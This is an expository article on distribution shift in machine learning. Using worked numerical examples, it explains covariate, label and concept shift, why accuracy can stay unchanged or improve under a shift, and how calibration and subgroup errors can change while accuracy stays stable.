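# When and why distribution shift fails to degrade a model's performance

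## Distribution shift and its three standard kinds

A classifier is a rule that takes an input, such as an X-ray image or an email, and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "spam". Developers usually obtain the rule by machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs agree well with the labels on a set of training examples. They usually measure the classifier by its error rate, the share of cases it labels incorrectly. Accuracy is the share it labels correctly. Developers estimate both by running the finished classifier on labelled examples held back from training.

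The estimate applies to later cases only if they resemble the held-back ones. Most of machine learning assumes that they do, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. Under this assumption, known as IID ("independent and identically distributed"), the training examples and the future cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model is used on.

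*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had blood from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate these two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet without detecting the disease at all. The sick and healthy men who would take the test would not differ in most of these ways.

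Cases like this one explain why people generally expect a shift to lower accuracy. It often does, but it can also leave accuracy unchanged or raise it, depending partly on which part of the distribution changes.

### Two factorisations and three shifts

A classifier f predicts a label Y from an input X. The source distribution P is the joint distribution of X and Y on which developers trained or first evaluated the classifier, and the target distribution Q is the one on which they use or judge it. The classifier's error rate is P(f(X) ≠ Y) on the source and Q(f(X) ≠ Y) on the target. The change in error is the target rate minus the source rate, so a positive change means that the classifier does worse on the target.

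If Q may differ from P in any way whatever, source performance implies nothing about target performance. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case: the images stay the same, but from now on every "cat" counts as a dog and every "dog" as a cat. A perfect classifier becomes wrong every time, and nobody could find this out from the images alone. To get any further one has to restrict what can change, and probability theory offers two ways of cutting the joint distribution into pieces:

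P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The upper line corresponds to picking an input and then picking a label according to its probability given that input. The lower line corresponds to picking a label, say "pneumonia", and then picking an input from those that pneumonia produces. Both describe the same distribution. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays fixed.

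Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, so Q(X) ≠ P(X), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same, so Q(Y | X) = P(Y | X). ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) González and colleagues give the example of a model that tracks favourable and unfavourable tweets about a politician. When Twitter raised the maximum tweet length from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, long tweets became more common, but the extra length did not make a given tweet more or less likely to be favourable.

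Under label shift, the class frequencies change, so Q(Y) ≠ P(Y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so Q(X | Y) = P(X | Y). In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January the same detector flags 5% of patients. An outbreak has made pneumonia more common, but it still looks the same on an X-ray.

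Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the input, written Q(Y | X) ≠ P(Y | X). In one of the textbook's examples, psychiatrists revise the diagnostic criteria for mental illness, and a patient with the same history can then receive a different diagnosis. Many labels also come from a cut-off on a continuous quantity, and González and colleagues point out that raising the cut-off turns some positives into negatives without changing the inputs. They study only concept shifts that leave P(X) unchanged, because if every factor changed at once, nothing stable would be left to learn from.

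The names are less settled than the definitions. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift, global drift and class-prior change, and many papers call concept shift "Y|X shift". Sources also use the same example for different kinds of shift. American regional words for soft drinks, "soda" and "pop", illustrate concept shift in *Dive into Deep Learning* and covariate shift in the lecture notes *Distribution shift* by Wong (2022). Both can be right, because regional usage changes the inputs when the word is part of the text a model reads, but changes the correct output for the same input when a translation system has to produce the word.

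A more compact way to tell the shifts apart uses the density ratio, which measures how much more likely a case is under the target than under the source. With p and q for the source and target densities, it is

w(x, y) = q(x, y) / p(x, y).

Under covariate shift, the factor for the label given the input cancels, leaving q(x)/p(x), which depends only on the input. Under label shift, the factor for the input given the label cancels, leaving q(y)/p(y), which depends only on the label. Tasche (2023) sets out both results in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, assuming that every case possible under the target is also possible under the source.

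*Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates covariate shift with a cat-and-dog classifier that learns from photographs and then faces cartoons. If the source contains no cartoons, the source data don't determine the probability of "cat" given a cartoon, so the claim that this probability "stays the same" means little. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats the existing definition of a Y|X shift as ill-defined and builds a substitute from entropic optimal transport, a method for matching the points of one distribution with nearby points of another.

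### How the kinds overlap

The three definitions do not sort shifts into separate boxes. Suppose that a pure label shift has occurred, so that Q(x | y) = P(x | y). Bayes' rule on the target gives

Q(y | x) = P(x | y) Q(y) / Q(x),

and Bayes' rule on the source gives P(x | y) = P(y | x) P(x) / P(y). Substituting the latter into the former yields

Q(y | x) = P(y | x) × Q(y)/P(y) × P(x)/Q(x).

The last factor is the same for every label, so it only rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Q(y | x) is therefore proportional to P(y | x) Q(y)/P(y). If the class frequencies change, the probability of a label given the input normally changes too, and the label shift then also fits the definition of concept shift. Lipton and colleagues observe that during an epidemic, a cough becomes stronger evidence of pneumonia, although pneumonia causes coughing just as often as before. *Shift Happens* (2021)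 describes how a developer who knows the new class frequencies can use the formula to update a model's output probabilities.

In an invented example, the only input is whether a patient's X-ray shows a shadow, and the label is whether the patient has pneumonia. In the source distribution, 20% of patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears in 80% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without it. The table compares this source with three possible targets.

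| | Patients with a shadow | Patients with pneumonia | Pneumonia, if shadow | Pneumonia, if no shadow | Shadow, if pneumonia | Shadow, if no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 20% | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Target after label shift | 50% | 60% | 96% | 24% | 80% | 5% |
| Target after covariate shift | 50% | 42.5% | 80% | 5% | 94% | 17% |
| Target after concept shift | 20% | 16% | 60% | 5% | 75% | 10% |

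Under the label shift, pneumonia becomes three times as common and its absence half as common. For a patient with a shadow, the formula gives a weight of 0.80 × 3 = 2.4 to pneumonia and 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1 to its absence, so the probability of pneumonia is 2.4/2.5, or 96%.

Label shift is also covariate shift when the input fully determines the label. In that case, P(y | x) is always either 0 or 1. Multiplying a zero by the ratio of class frequencies leaves it at zero, and rescaling returns the other value to 1, so the shift changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). González and colleagues give an example with two classes whose inputs lie in separate intervals of the number line, where changing the class frequencies satisfies both definitions. To keep the categories separate, they also require covariate shift to change P(X | Y), which the usual definition does not. Legible handwritten digits come close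 to this case because almost nobody disagrees about what a clear 7 is, but diagnosis from an X-ray does not.

Covariate shift usually changes the class frequencies too, because the frequencies in the target are an average of P(y | x) over the new inputs. In the table, pneumonia rises from 20% to 42.5% of patients although only the share of patients with a shadow has changed. A rise in the frequency of a class therefore doesn't by itself establish a label shift.

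In both middle rows, half the patients have a shadow, so a clinic with X-rays but no diagnoses could not tell the two targets apart, even though 60% of patients have pneumonia in one and 42.5% in the other. Tasche notes that, in general, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift when the target labels are missing. With richer inputs, one can sometimes rule out label shift because no mixture of the source classes' input distributions matches the target's. But covariate shift is compatible with any target input distribution that stays within the range of the source.

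### Why causal direction matters

Knowing how the data arose can sometimes settle what the data alone leave open. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) starts from the idea that a mechanism, the process that turns a cause into its effect, carries no information about how often each cause occurs. If the causes become more or less frequent, we therefore have no reason to expect the mechanism to change too.

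When inputs cause labels, the causal mechanism is P(Y | X). A change in the input distribution gives no reason to expect P(Y | X) to change, so covariate shift is the natural description. When labels cause inputs, the mechanism is P(X | Y), and label shift is the natural description. In handwriting, for example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In such cases, P(Y | X) depends on both P(X | Y) and the class frequencies, so it changes when the frequencies change.

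Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest testing the causal direction by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. In their example of skin lesions, editing the picture would not change a label that came from a biopsy, because the disease causes both the laboratory result and the lesion's appearance. It could change the label if a dermatologist had judged the lesion "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by looking at it. The causal direction can therefore differ between similar pictures, depending on who or what supplied the labels. The test does not always give a clear answer. A radiologist's report seems to follow from the scan, but the radiologist may also have relied on blood tests that the model never receives.

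Causal direction makes one description more plausible but doesn't guarantee it. The way researchers select cases can change both factors at once, as in the biopsy data, where doctors send only suspicious-looking lesions for biopsy. A trained model may also need to change even when P(Y | X) is stable. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from limited data tends to favour simple functions that fit well where source inputs are common but may fit badly where target inputs are common.

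There is also evidence against treating covariate shift as the default. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the most common kind, although many benchmarks implicitly focus on changes in P(X). Five datasets is a small sample, and as the derivation above implies, P(Y | X) can change without anyone redefining the labels.

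### Two questions about harm

Saying that a shift hurts performance can mean either that a fixed model's error differs between source and target, or that a model trained on other data does worse on the target than a model trained on the target itself.

The pneumonia example shows how much the answers can differ. The rule "shadow means pneumonia" is wrong for 8% of source patients and 12.5% of patients after the covariate shift, so the fixed model's error rises by 4.5 percentage points. But a shadow still means pneumonia in 80% of cases, and its absence still means no pneumonia in 95%. A clinic that trained on the target would have learned the same rule and had the same 12.5% error, so the whole increase comes from the target being harder, not from training on the source.

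*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, tests a model that finds wheat heads in photographs of fields. Some regions grow wheat more densely, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out regardless of the training data. Comparing one model's scores on source and target regions therefore mixes the effect of unfamiliar data with the difficulty of the fields. WILDS instead kept the target photographs fixed and varied the training set. A model trained on a mixture of source and target regions reached 63.3% average accuracy across regions, against 49.6% for one trained only on source regions, so the lack of target data in training did reduce accuracy here. The ideal comparison, with a model trained entirely on target data, needed more labelled target examples than any of the WILDS datasets could set aside for training.

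Baby, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift*, also keep the two set-ups apart, and they use a formula for log-loss that helps explain the difference. Log-loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the true label. A model's log-loss on the target is the sum of two terms: the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the true Q(Y | X), and the uncertainty that remains in the labels even when Q(Y | X) is known exactly. Both terms can change between source and target when the model is fixed, but only the mismatch can change when the target is fixed and the training data vary.

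Baby and colleagues conclude that performance falls in both set-ups as the share of dissimilar data grows. Their theorem supports a weaker claim. It assumes perfect training and shows only that the log-loss lies between two bounds that never decrease, so the loss itself need not rise. They acknowledge that without perfect training "a seemingly bad model can perform surprisingly well".

Most of what follows concerns a fixed model, whose error depends on how much probability the source and the target each place on its mistake region, the set of input-label pairs it gets wrong. Research on choosing training data has mostly asked how to limit the harm from training on a distribution other than the target. *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning* (Medvedev, Attias and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical situation as wanting to detect pedestrians in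 New York but having training images only from California. But *Shift is Good* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do better on a target after training on a different distribution, even when unlimited target data are available.

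## The general condition for unchanged accuracy

### The mistake region

A classifier's error rate is the probability of its mistake region M, which is P(M) on the source and Q(M) on the target. The change in error is therefore

Q(M) − P(M).

Accuracy stays the same exactly when M has the same total probability under both distributions. This holds for every kind of shift, including one that changes all the factors at once. Probability can move among the pairs that the classifier gets right, or from one mistake to another, without changing accuracy. Only movement into or out of M affects accuracy, and movement in can cancel movement out.

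The rule "shadow means pneumonia" is wrong when a patient has a shadow but no pneumonia (a false alarm) or pneumonia but no shadow (a miss). The table compares the earlier source with a new invented target, and its last column gives the density ratio w.

| Type of patient | The rule is | Source | Target | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow, pneumonia | right | 16% | 60% | 3.75 |
| Shadow, no pneumonia | wrong | 4% | 1% | 0.25 |
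| No shadow, pneumonia | wrong | 4% | 7% | 1.75 |
| No shadow, no pneumonia | right | 76% | 32% | 0.42 |

The share of patients with pneumonia rises from 20% to 67%, yet the rule is wrong for 8% of patients in both distributions because false alarms fall by three percentage points and missed cases rise by three.

Exact equality is rare, and a finite sample could not confirm it. If a clinic checks the rule on 1,000 patients from each distribution, the measured error rates can easily differ by two percentage points by chance. It therefore makes sense to choose a tolerance in advance and call a shift harmful if it worsens the chosen performance measure by more than that, and benign otherwise.

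### The covariance form

Weighting each source case by w turns a source average into a target average. Let 1_M be the mistake indicator, which equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. Then Q(M) is the source average of w × 1_M, and subtracting P(M) gives

Q(M) − P(M) = E_P[(w − 1) 1_M],

where E_P means the average under the source. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, prove this as Lemma A.12, before testing a detector of harmful shifts for a class of pre-trained models.

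The target probabilities sum to one, so w has an average of 1 under the source. P(M) therefore equals E_P[w] × E_P[1_M], and the change in error is a covariance:

Q(M) − P(M) = Cov_P(w, 1_M).

Error rises if the shift makes the cases the classifier gets wrong more common overall, and falls if it makes them less common. If the classifier makes some mistakes on the source, its error stays the same exactly when w averages 1 over those mistakes. In the table, false alarms and missed cases are equally common in the source, so their density ratios, 0.25 and 1.75, average to 1.

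Unlike the plain difference Q(M) − P(M), the covariance form requires that every case possible under the target also be possible under the source. Suppose that a cat-and-dog classifier's inputs change from photographs to cartoons, so that the source and target have no cases in common. If it mislabels 10% of the photographs and 10% of the cartoons, its error rate does not change. If it instead mislabels half of the cartoons, its error rate rises by 40 percentage points, but the covariance is still zero because w is zero for every photograph.

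### Distance between the distributions

The total-variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Since M is one such event,

|Q(M) − P(M)| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The two sides are equal when all the probability that moves goes from correct cases to mistakes, or all of it moves from mistakes to correct cases. In the pneumonia table, 47% of the probability moves, so the bound allows a target error anywhere from 0% to 55%, but the actual error is still 8%. In the cartoon example, the distance is 1, its maximum, and the error need not change.

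Nguyen and colleagues derive a bound twice as large, 2 × TV(P, Q). They say it is exact when the whole shift lies inside the mistake region M and changes the density there in only one direction. But any probability that M gains must come from outside it, so only identical distributions can meet this condition.

Distance also doesn't show whether a shift will raise or lower error. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with two shifts of equal size, one of which moves probability into the mistake region and the other out of it. However, a classifier with 8% error can improve by at most 8 percentage points but can worsen by as many as 92. This is a reason to worry about large shifts when a classifier starts out accurate, though it doesn't make harm inevitable.

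### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, point out that total variation has two drawbacks here. Nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it takes account of events that have nothing to do with the mistakes a classifier could make. They replace it with a distance that depends on H, the set of classifiers that the learning algorithm can choose from. For every classifier h in H that sorts inputs into two classes, their bound is

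target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ.

The distance d, called the HΔH-divergence, measures how much disagreement between classifiers can change from source to target inputs. Half of d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. It can be estimated from unlabeled samples of inputs. The bound then has an extra term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow and is larger for a more flexible set of classifiers.

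The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves. Call that classifier h*. The proof has three steps:

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. Their disagreement rate on the target is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus ½d.
3. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

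Adding these gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. The steps are deliberately pessimistic. For example, step 1 counts every disagreement with h* as a further mistake by h, even where h is right and h* is wrong.

In the pneumonia example, the bound on the target error is 65%, about eight times the true value. With one yes-or-no input, H contains only four rules: shadow means pneumonia, shadow means no pneumonia, everyone has pneumonia, and nobody does. Two different rules can disagree about the patients with a shadow, the patients without one, or everybody. Half of d is therefore the change in the share of patients with a shadow, which rises 41 points, from 20% to 61%. The best joint rule is the one already in use, with 8% error on each distribution, so λ is 16%. Adding the source error gives 8% + 41% + 16% = 65%.

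Swapping source and target in the proof shows that error can't fall by more than ½d + λ either. A large distance therefore allows a large change in either direction but doesn't imply that any change occurs.

Distance can still be informative. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, with clothing reviews as the target. For two of the source categories, books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 1/2, the error rate of random guessing, so the bound was useless as a numerical forecast. But training on more distant categories gave higher error on clothing. Because the target stayed fixed while the training data varied, this result supports using distance to choose a training set more than to predict how one model's error will change.

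Unlike a large d, a large λ implies harm for a classifier that does well on the source. No classifier in H can have a combined error below λ, so the target error of h is at least λ minus its source error. If λ is 40% and the source error is 5%, the target error must be at least 35%. But λ is hard to find. Bounds of this family nearly always contain such a term, and estimating it usually takes labelled target data, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). With enough of those labels, one could measure the target error directly.

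### Probabilities and rankings

The covariance formula also works for other losses. If ℓ is the loss on a single prediction, the change in average loss is Cov_P(w, ℓ), given the same overlap condition. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) uses the underlying reweighting step, for any loss, to study people who change their features in response to a classifier. A density ratio can be uncorrelated with mistakes but positively correlated with another loss, so a shift can leave accuracy unchanged while increasing the average of that other loss.

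Suppose the clinic's model also reports an 80% probability of pneumonia for patients with a shadow and 5% for those without. Both figures are correct on the source, but on the target in the table the true figures are 98% and 18%. The error rate of the model's yes-or-no output is still 8%, but the log-loss rises from 0.26 to 0.38. The calibration error, the average gap between the reported probability and the actual frequency, rises from zero to 16 percentage points. A doctor who relies on the probabilities therefore underestimates the risk for every patient.

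Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that accuracy alone cannot, in general, show whether a model's probabilities are still calibrated after a shift. Their proof uses a language model as a judge, which estimates the probability that each of another model's answers is correct. The judge gives half the answers a probability of 1/4 and the other half 3/4. On the source, these probabilities are right, so half of all answers are correct. They are still right on one possible target but reversed on another, where answers scored 1/4 are correct three-quarters of the time and answers scored 3/4 are correct a quarter of the time. Half of all answers are correct on both targets too, but the judge's calibration error is 0 on the first and 1/2 on the second.

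Here, the answering model's accuracy stays constant. If the judge labelled each answer right or wrong, with a cut-off at 1/2, the judge's accuracy would fall from 75% to 25% on the reversed target. The proof therefore concerns what we can infer from the answering model's accuracy about the judge's confidence in it. In the pneumonia example, by contrast, a single model keeps its accuracy but loses its calibration.

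Afrin and Shihab also tested accuracy as a proxy for calibration. They fitted a correction to a judge's scores on one task and applied it to another, in 448 combinations of judge and tasks. The correction tended to do worse when the difference in accuracy between the tasks was larger, but the correlation was only 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55). It was 0.09 with answers from a different model. The study covered only eight judges and eight tasks, so it can't rule out a moderate relationship, but it gives little support for using accuracy this way.

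In medical models, too, some performance measures stay stable over time while others change, but the stable measure is usually the c-statistic. The c-statistic is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. It depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving every predicted risk would not change it.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. Between 2001 and 2011, its c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Over the same period, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

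In a more recent case, *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) followed a model that predicts severe tooth loss and was kept unchanged from 2016. By 2024 its c-statistic had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its calibration error had grown fivefold, from 0.007 to 0.035, and there were 21% fewer cases than the model predicted.

### Gains and losses in subgroups

An overall error rate is the average of subgroup error rates, weighted by subgroup size. In the pneumonia table, the rule's error rate falls from 20% to under 2% among patients with a shadow and rises from 5% to 18% among patients without one. The drop in the first group removes mistakes on 3% of all patients, and the rise in the second adds mistakes on another 3%, so the overall rate stays at 8%. But a patient whom the rule clears now has an 18% chance of having pneumonia, up from 5%.

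Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, give the example of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the change within some group of patients may be large enough to cause harm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends tests that can detect such changes even when overall performance is stable.

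Error can even rise in every subgroup while overall error stays the same. Suppose half the patients in one hospital are complex cases, and a model is wrong for 25% of them and 5% of the others, or 15% overall. In another hospital, the model is wrong for 30% of complex cases and 10% of the others, but only a quarter of the patients are complex. Its overall error there is 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10%, which is also 15%.

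## When a change in the inputs does no harm

Under covariate shift, the classifier's chance of erring on any particular input stays the same, and only the mix of inputs changes. Let r(x) be the conditional error, the probability that the classifier mislabels input x. It depends on the classifier's output for x and on how likely each label is given x, and neither changes. The density ratio depends only on the input too, so one can average the mistake indicator over the labels at each input, and the covariance formula becomes

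Q(M) − P(M) = Cov_P(w(X), r(X)).

Error therefore rises if inputs that the classifier often gets wrong become more common. A developer can estimate r from labelled source data and w from unlabelled inputs, and so can predict the change in error without target labels, provided that P(Y | X) has stayed the same.

### Four ways to avoid a rise in error

Suppose a classifier's inputs fall into three regions, where its error rates are 2%, 10% and 30%. The table compares a source distribution with three invented target distributions.

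| | Easy inputs (2% error) | Medium inputs (10% error) | Hard inputs (30% error) | Probability that moves | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 30% | 20% | – | 10% |
| Target A | 25% | 65% | 10% | 35% | 10% |
| Target B | 70% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 6.4% |
| Target C | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 18.4% |

Target A is the furthest from the source in total-variation distance, yet it is the only one with the same error.

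In the simplest case where error stays the same, the classifier errs equally often on every input. The conditional error r is then constant, so it has zero covariance with any density ratio. For example, if clerks mistype 5% of the labels at random, an otherwise perfect classifier has 5% error whatever inputs it receives. Conditional error is rarely exactly constant, but it also helps if it is nearly so. If r lay between 8% and 12% everywhere, no covariate shift could change the overall error by more than four percentage points.

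A shift can also be harmless when conditional error varies widely across inputs, provided that probability moves only between equally hard inputs. Suppose the medium region consists of images from two scanners, and the classifier has 10% error on both. In the source, 25% of all images come from the old scanner and 5% from the new one, and in the target these shares are swapped. A fifth of the probability has moved, but the shares of easy, medium and hard inputs stay the same. In the formula, w averages 1 among the inputs at each level of r.

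In target A, the overall error stays at 10% because two changes cancel. A quarter of all cases move from the easy region to the medium one, where error is 8 points higher, which adds 2 points to the overall error. Another 10% move from the hard region to the medium one, where error is 20 points lower, which removes 2 points. Whether a shift is benign depends on the classifier as well as the shift. Another classifier, with errors of 2%, 20% and 15% in the easy, medium and hard regions, also has 10% error on the source but has 15% on target A.

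Target B is easier on average. Moving 10% of all cases from the medium region to the easy one lowers error by 0.8 points, and moving another 10% from the hard region to the easy one lowers it by 2.8 points. In target C, 30% of cases move from the easy region to the hard one, which raises error by 8.4 points.

### Label ambiguity and the model's own mistakes

The same conditional error can have different causes. Inputs in the hard region might all be ambiguous, each with a 30% chance of carrying the less likely label, so no classifier could do better there. Or their labels might be clear, and the classifier might get 30% of them wrong. Only avoidable mistakes count towards regret, the gap between a classifier's error and the lowest error achievable on the same distribution.

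Ambiguous inputs affect all models alike, whereas the mistakes a model could avoid vary from one model to another. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) gives an example of each. In the first, a shift makes ambiguous examples rarer, which should help most models in roughly the same way. In the second, handwritten characters move to a different part of the image. This typically hurts fully connected networks, which have separate weights for each position, but has little effect on convolutional networks, which apply the same filters everywhere.

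### Correct specification

A model may make few avoidable mistakes even on inputs that were rare in the source distribution if it has learned a rule that holds for all inputs. In statistics, a parametric model is a family of conditional distributions p_θ(y | x), one for each value of the parameters θ. The model is correctly specified if some value θ* gives the true P(Y | X) at every input that matters.

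Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which is the same as minimising average log-loss. Feng and Tian (2024), in the course slides *Lecture 3*, give a short argument for why it can cope with covariate shift. At any input x, the expected log-loss of θ exceeds that of θ* by

KL(p_θ*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)) ≥ 0,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. So θ* is at least as good as any other θ at each input separately, and therefore also on average over any distribution of inputs. Source data and target data favour the same parameters. If the source inputs vary enough to single out θ*, the estimate approaches it as the source sample grows, a property called consistency.

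This result goes back to Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), which compared ordinary maximum likelihood with versions that give some training cases more weight than others. In large samples, equal weights are optimal if the model is correctly specified. If the model is misspecified, it is optimal to weight each case by the ratio of its test density to its training density. In moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two.

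Weighting reduces precision because it makes the estimate depend on fewer cases. In target C, the density ratios of the three regions are 0.4, 1 and 2.5. With these weights, an average over 1,000 equally noisy source cases is about as precise as an unweighted average over 613. Losing precision may be worthwhile if it removes a bias, but a correctly specified model has no such bias in large samples.

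A straight line fitted to a curve shows what goes wrong under misspecification. Suppose y = x² for inputs between 0 and 2. In the source, 90% of inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the other 10% between 1 and 2. In the target, these shares are reversed.

| Fitted model | Slope of the line | Mean squared error on source | Mean squared error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, unweighted source data | 1.6 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
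| Line, source data weighted by w | 2.4 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Parabola, unweighted source data | – | 0 | 0 |

No line matches the curve everywhere, so the best line depends on where the inputs are. The unweighted fit follows the curve's gentler part, and its squared error is about four times as high on the target. Weighting improves the fit on the target inputs but worsens it on the source. A parabola is correctly specified here, so it fits both distributions without weighting.

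Shimodaira's result left open how well maximum likelihood works with limited data, and whether some method other than weighting could beat it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answer both questions for a broad set of parametric models. With n source examples, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected log-loss on the target exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

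Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and target, which measure how strongly the labels depend on each parameter at typical inputs. Without a shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. It grows when target predictions depend heavily on parameters that the source data barely determine. Ge and colleagues also prove that no method using only source labels can guarantee a better rate, and their result does not require a bounded density ratio.

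Ge and colleagues argue that the correctly specified case is increasingly relevant because large modern models can express almost any relation between inputs and labels. This argument is only partly convincing, because the theorem needs a sample that is large relative to the model, and a model flexible enough to express the true relation may have too many parameters for the source data to determine. They themselves cite a proof by Ma, Pathak and Wainwright that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for a class of nonparametric models, whose flexibility has no fixed limit.

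Even perfect specification removes only the regret, so error can still rise when the target distribution is harder, as it did after the covariate shift in the pneumonia example.

### Changes in the variance of the inputs

With a finite sample, even a correctly specified model has some estimation error, and a covariate shift can magnify or shrink it. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, begin with ordinary linear regression. They assume that the inputs follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero, and they describe a shift by how much the inputs vary in each direction. If there are m training examples, d input variables and label noise with variance σ², the expected squared error, not counting noise in the test labels, is

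σ² / (m − d − 1) × Σ vᵢ/λᵢ,

where λᵢ is the variance of source inputs in direction i and vᵢ is the variance of target inputs in the same direction. The directions are those along which the source inputs vary independently. Where source inputs hardly vary, regression estimates the slope poorly, and the mistake matters more if target inputs vary a lot there.

Suppose the inputs vary in two directions, with source variances of 4 and 1. Without a shift, the ratios of target to source variance sum to 2. If the target variances are 1 and 4, the sum is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25, so the error more than doubles. If they are 4.5 and 0.5, the sum is 1.125 + 0.5 = 1.625, so the error falls by 19%. The total variance is 5 in every case. The formula also implies that more varied source inputs would reduce the error. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2025) calls this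 effect "free-lunch covariate shift" in a related setting.

Tripuraneni and colleagues extend the idea to random-feature regression, which uses a neural network with one hidden layer and trains only the output layer, leaving the hidden layer's weights at their random starting values. Their analysis is exact in the limit where the numbers of examples, input variables and hidden units all grow in proportion. They call a shift easy if total variance does not rise and the ratio of target to source variance never falls from directions with less source variance to directions with more. They call it hard if total variance does not fall and the ratio never rises in that order.

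If total variance stays the same and label noise is low enough, a hard shift never lowers the error and an easy one never raises it, regardless of the network's size. Many shifts are neither hard nor easy, because the ratio goes up and down. Tripuraneni and colleagues construct two such shifts and show that which one is harder depends on the network's size. They also show that with more label noise, an easier shift can have a higher error than a harder one. In a longer analysis, they find that if the total variance changes, the outcome depends on further details of the model, though they note that many developers rescale inputs to a standard variance.

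A network is overparameterised when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data exactly, which here means more hidden units than training examples. A theorem shows that beyond that point, without a penalty on large weights, extra hidden units never increase target error. They also never widen the gap in error between a harder shift and an easier one, so a larger network loses no more from a hard shift, and gains no more from an easy one, than a smaller network does.

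The theory also predicts a linear relation between source error and target error across overparameterised networks of different sizes, with a slope of at least 1 for hard shifts and at most 1 for easy ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared this prediction with earlier results for classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each point of accuracy gained on the original test set, accuracy rose by 1.37 points on greyscale versions and by 0.95 points on a set of photographs whose labels annotators had largely agreed on. Both slopes fit the prediction, but the agreement is only suggestive because those classifiers differ in more than size and the theory describes a much simpler model.

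Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, show why overparameterisation can also turn a helpful shift into a harmful one. They study linear models with more input variables than training examples. Such a model can fit every training label exactly, noise included, and they choose the fit with the smallest weights. The source inputs vary strongly in k directions and weakly in many others. If the shift multiplies the strong variances by α and the weak ones by β, the error due to label noise changes by roughly

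(α − 1) k/n + (β − 1) n/R,

where n is the number of training examples and R is the effective number of weak directions, a measure of overparameterisation. The formula holds up to constant factors, in units of the label noise.

When k = 10 and n = 100, a shift that doubles the strong variances and cuts the weak ones to a tenth lowers the error from about 0.30 to 0.22 with R = 500, but raises it from about 0.11 to 0.20 with R = 10,000. The shift harms only the more overparameterised model, yet that model has the lower error on both source and target. A model whose error does not rise under a shift is therefore not necessarily the better choice.

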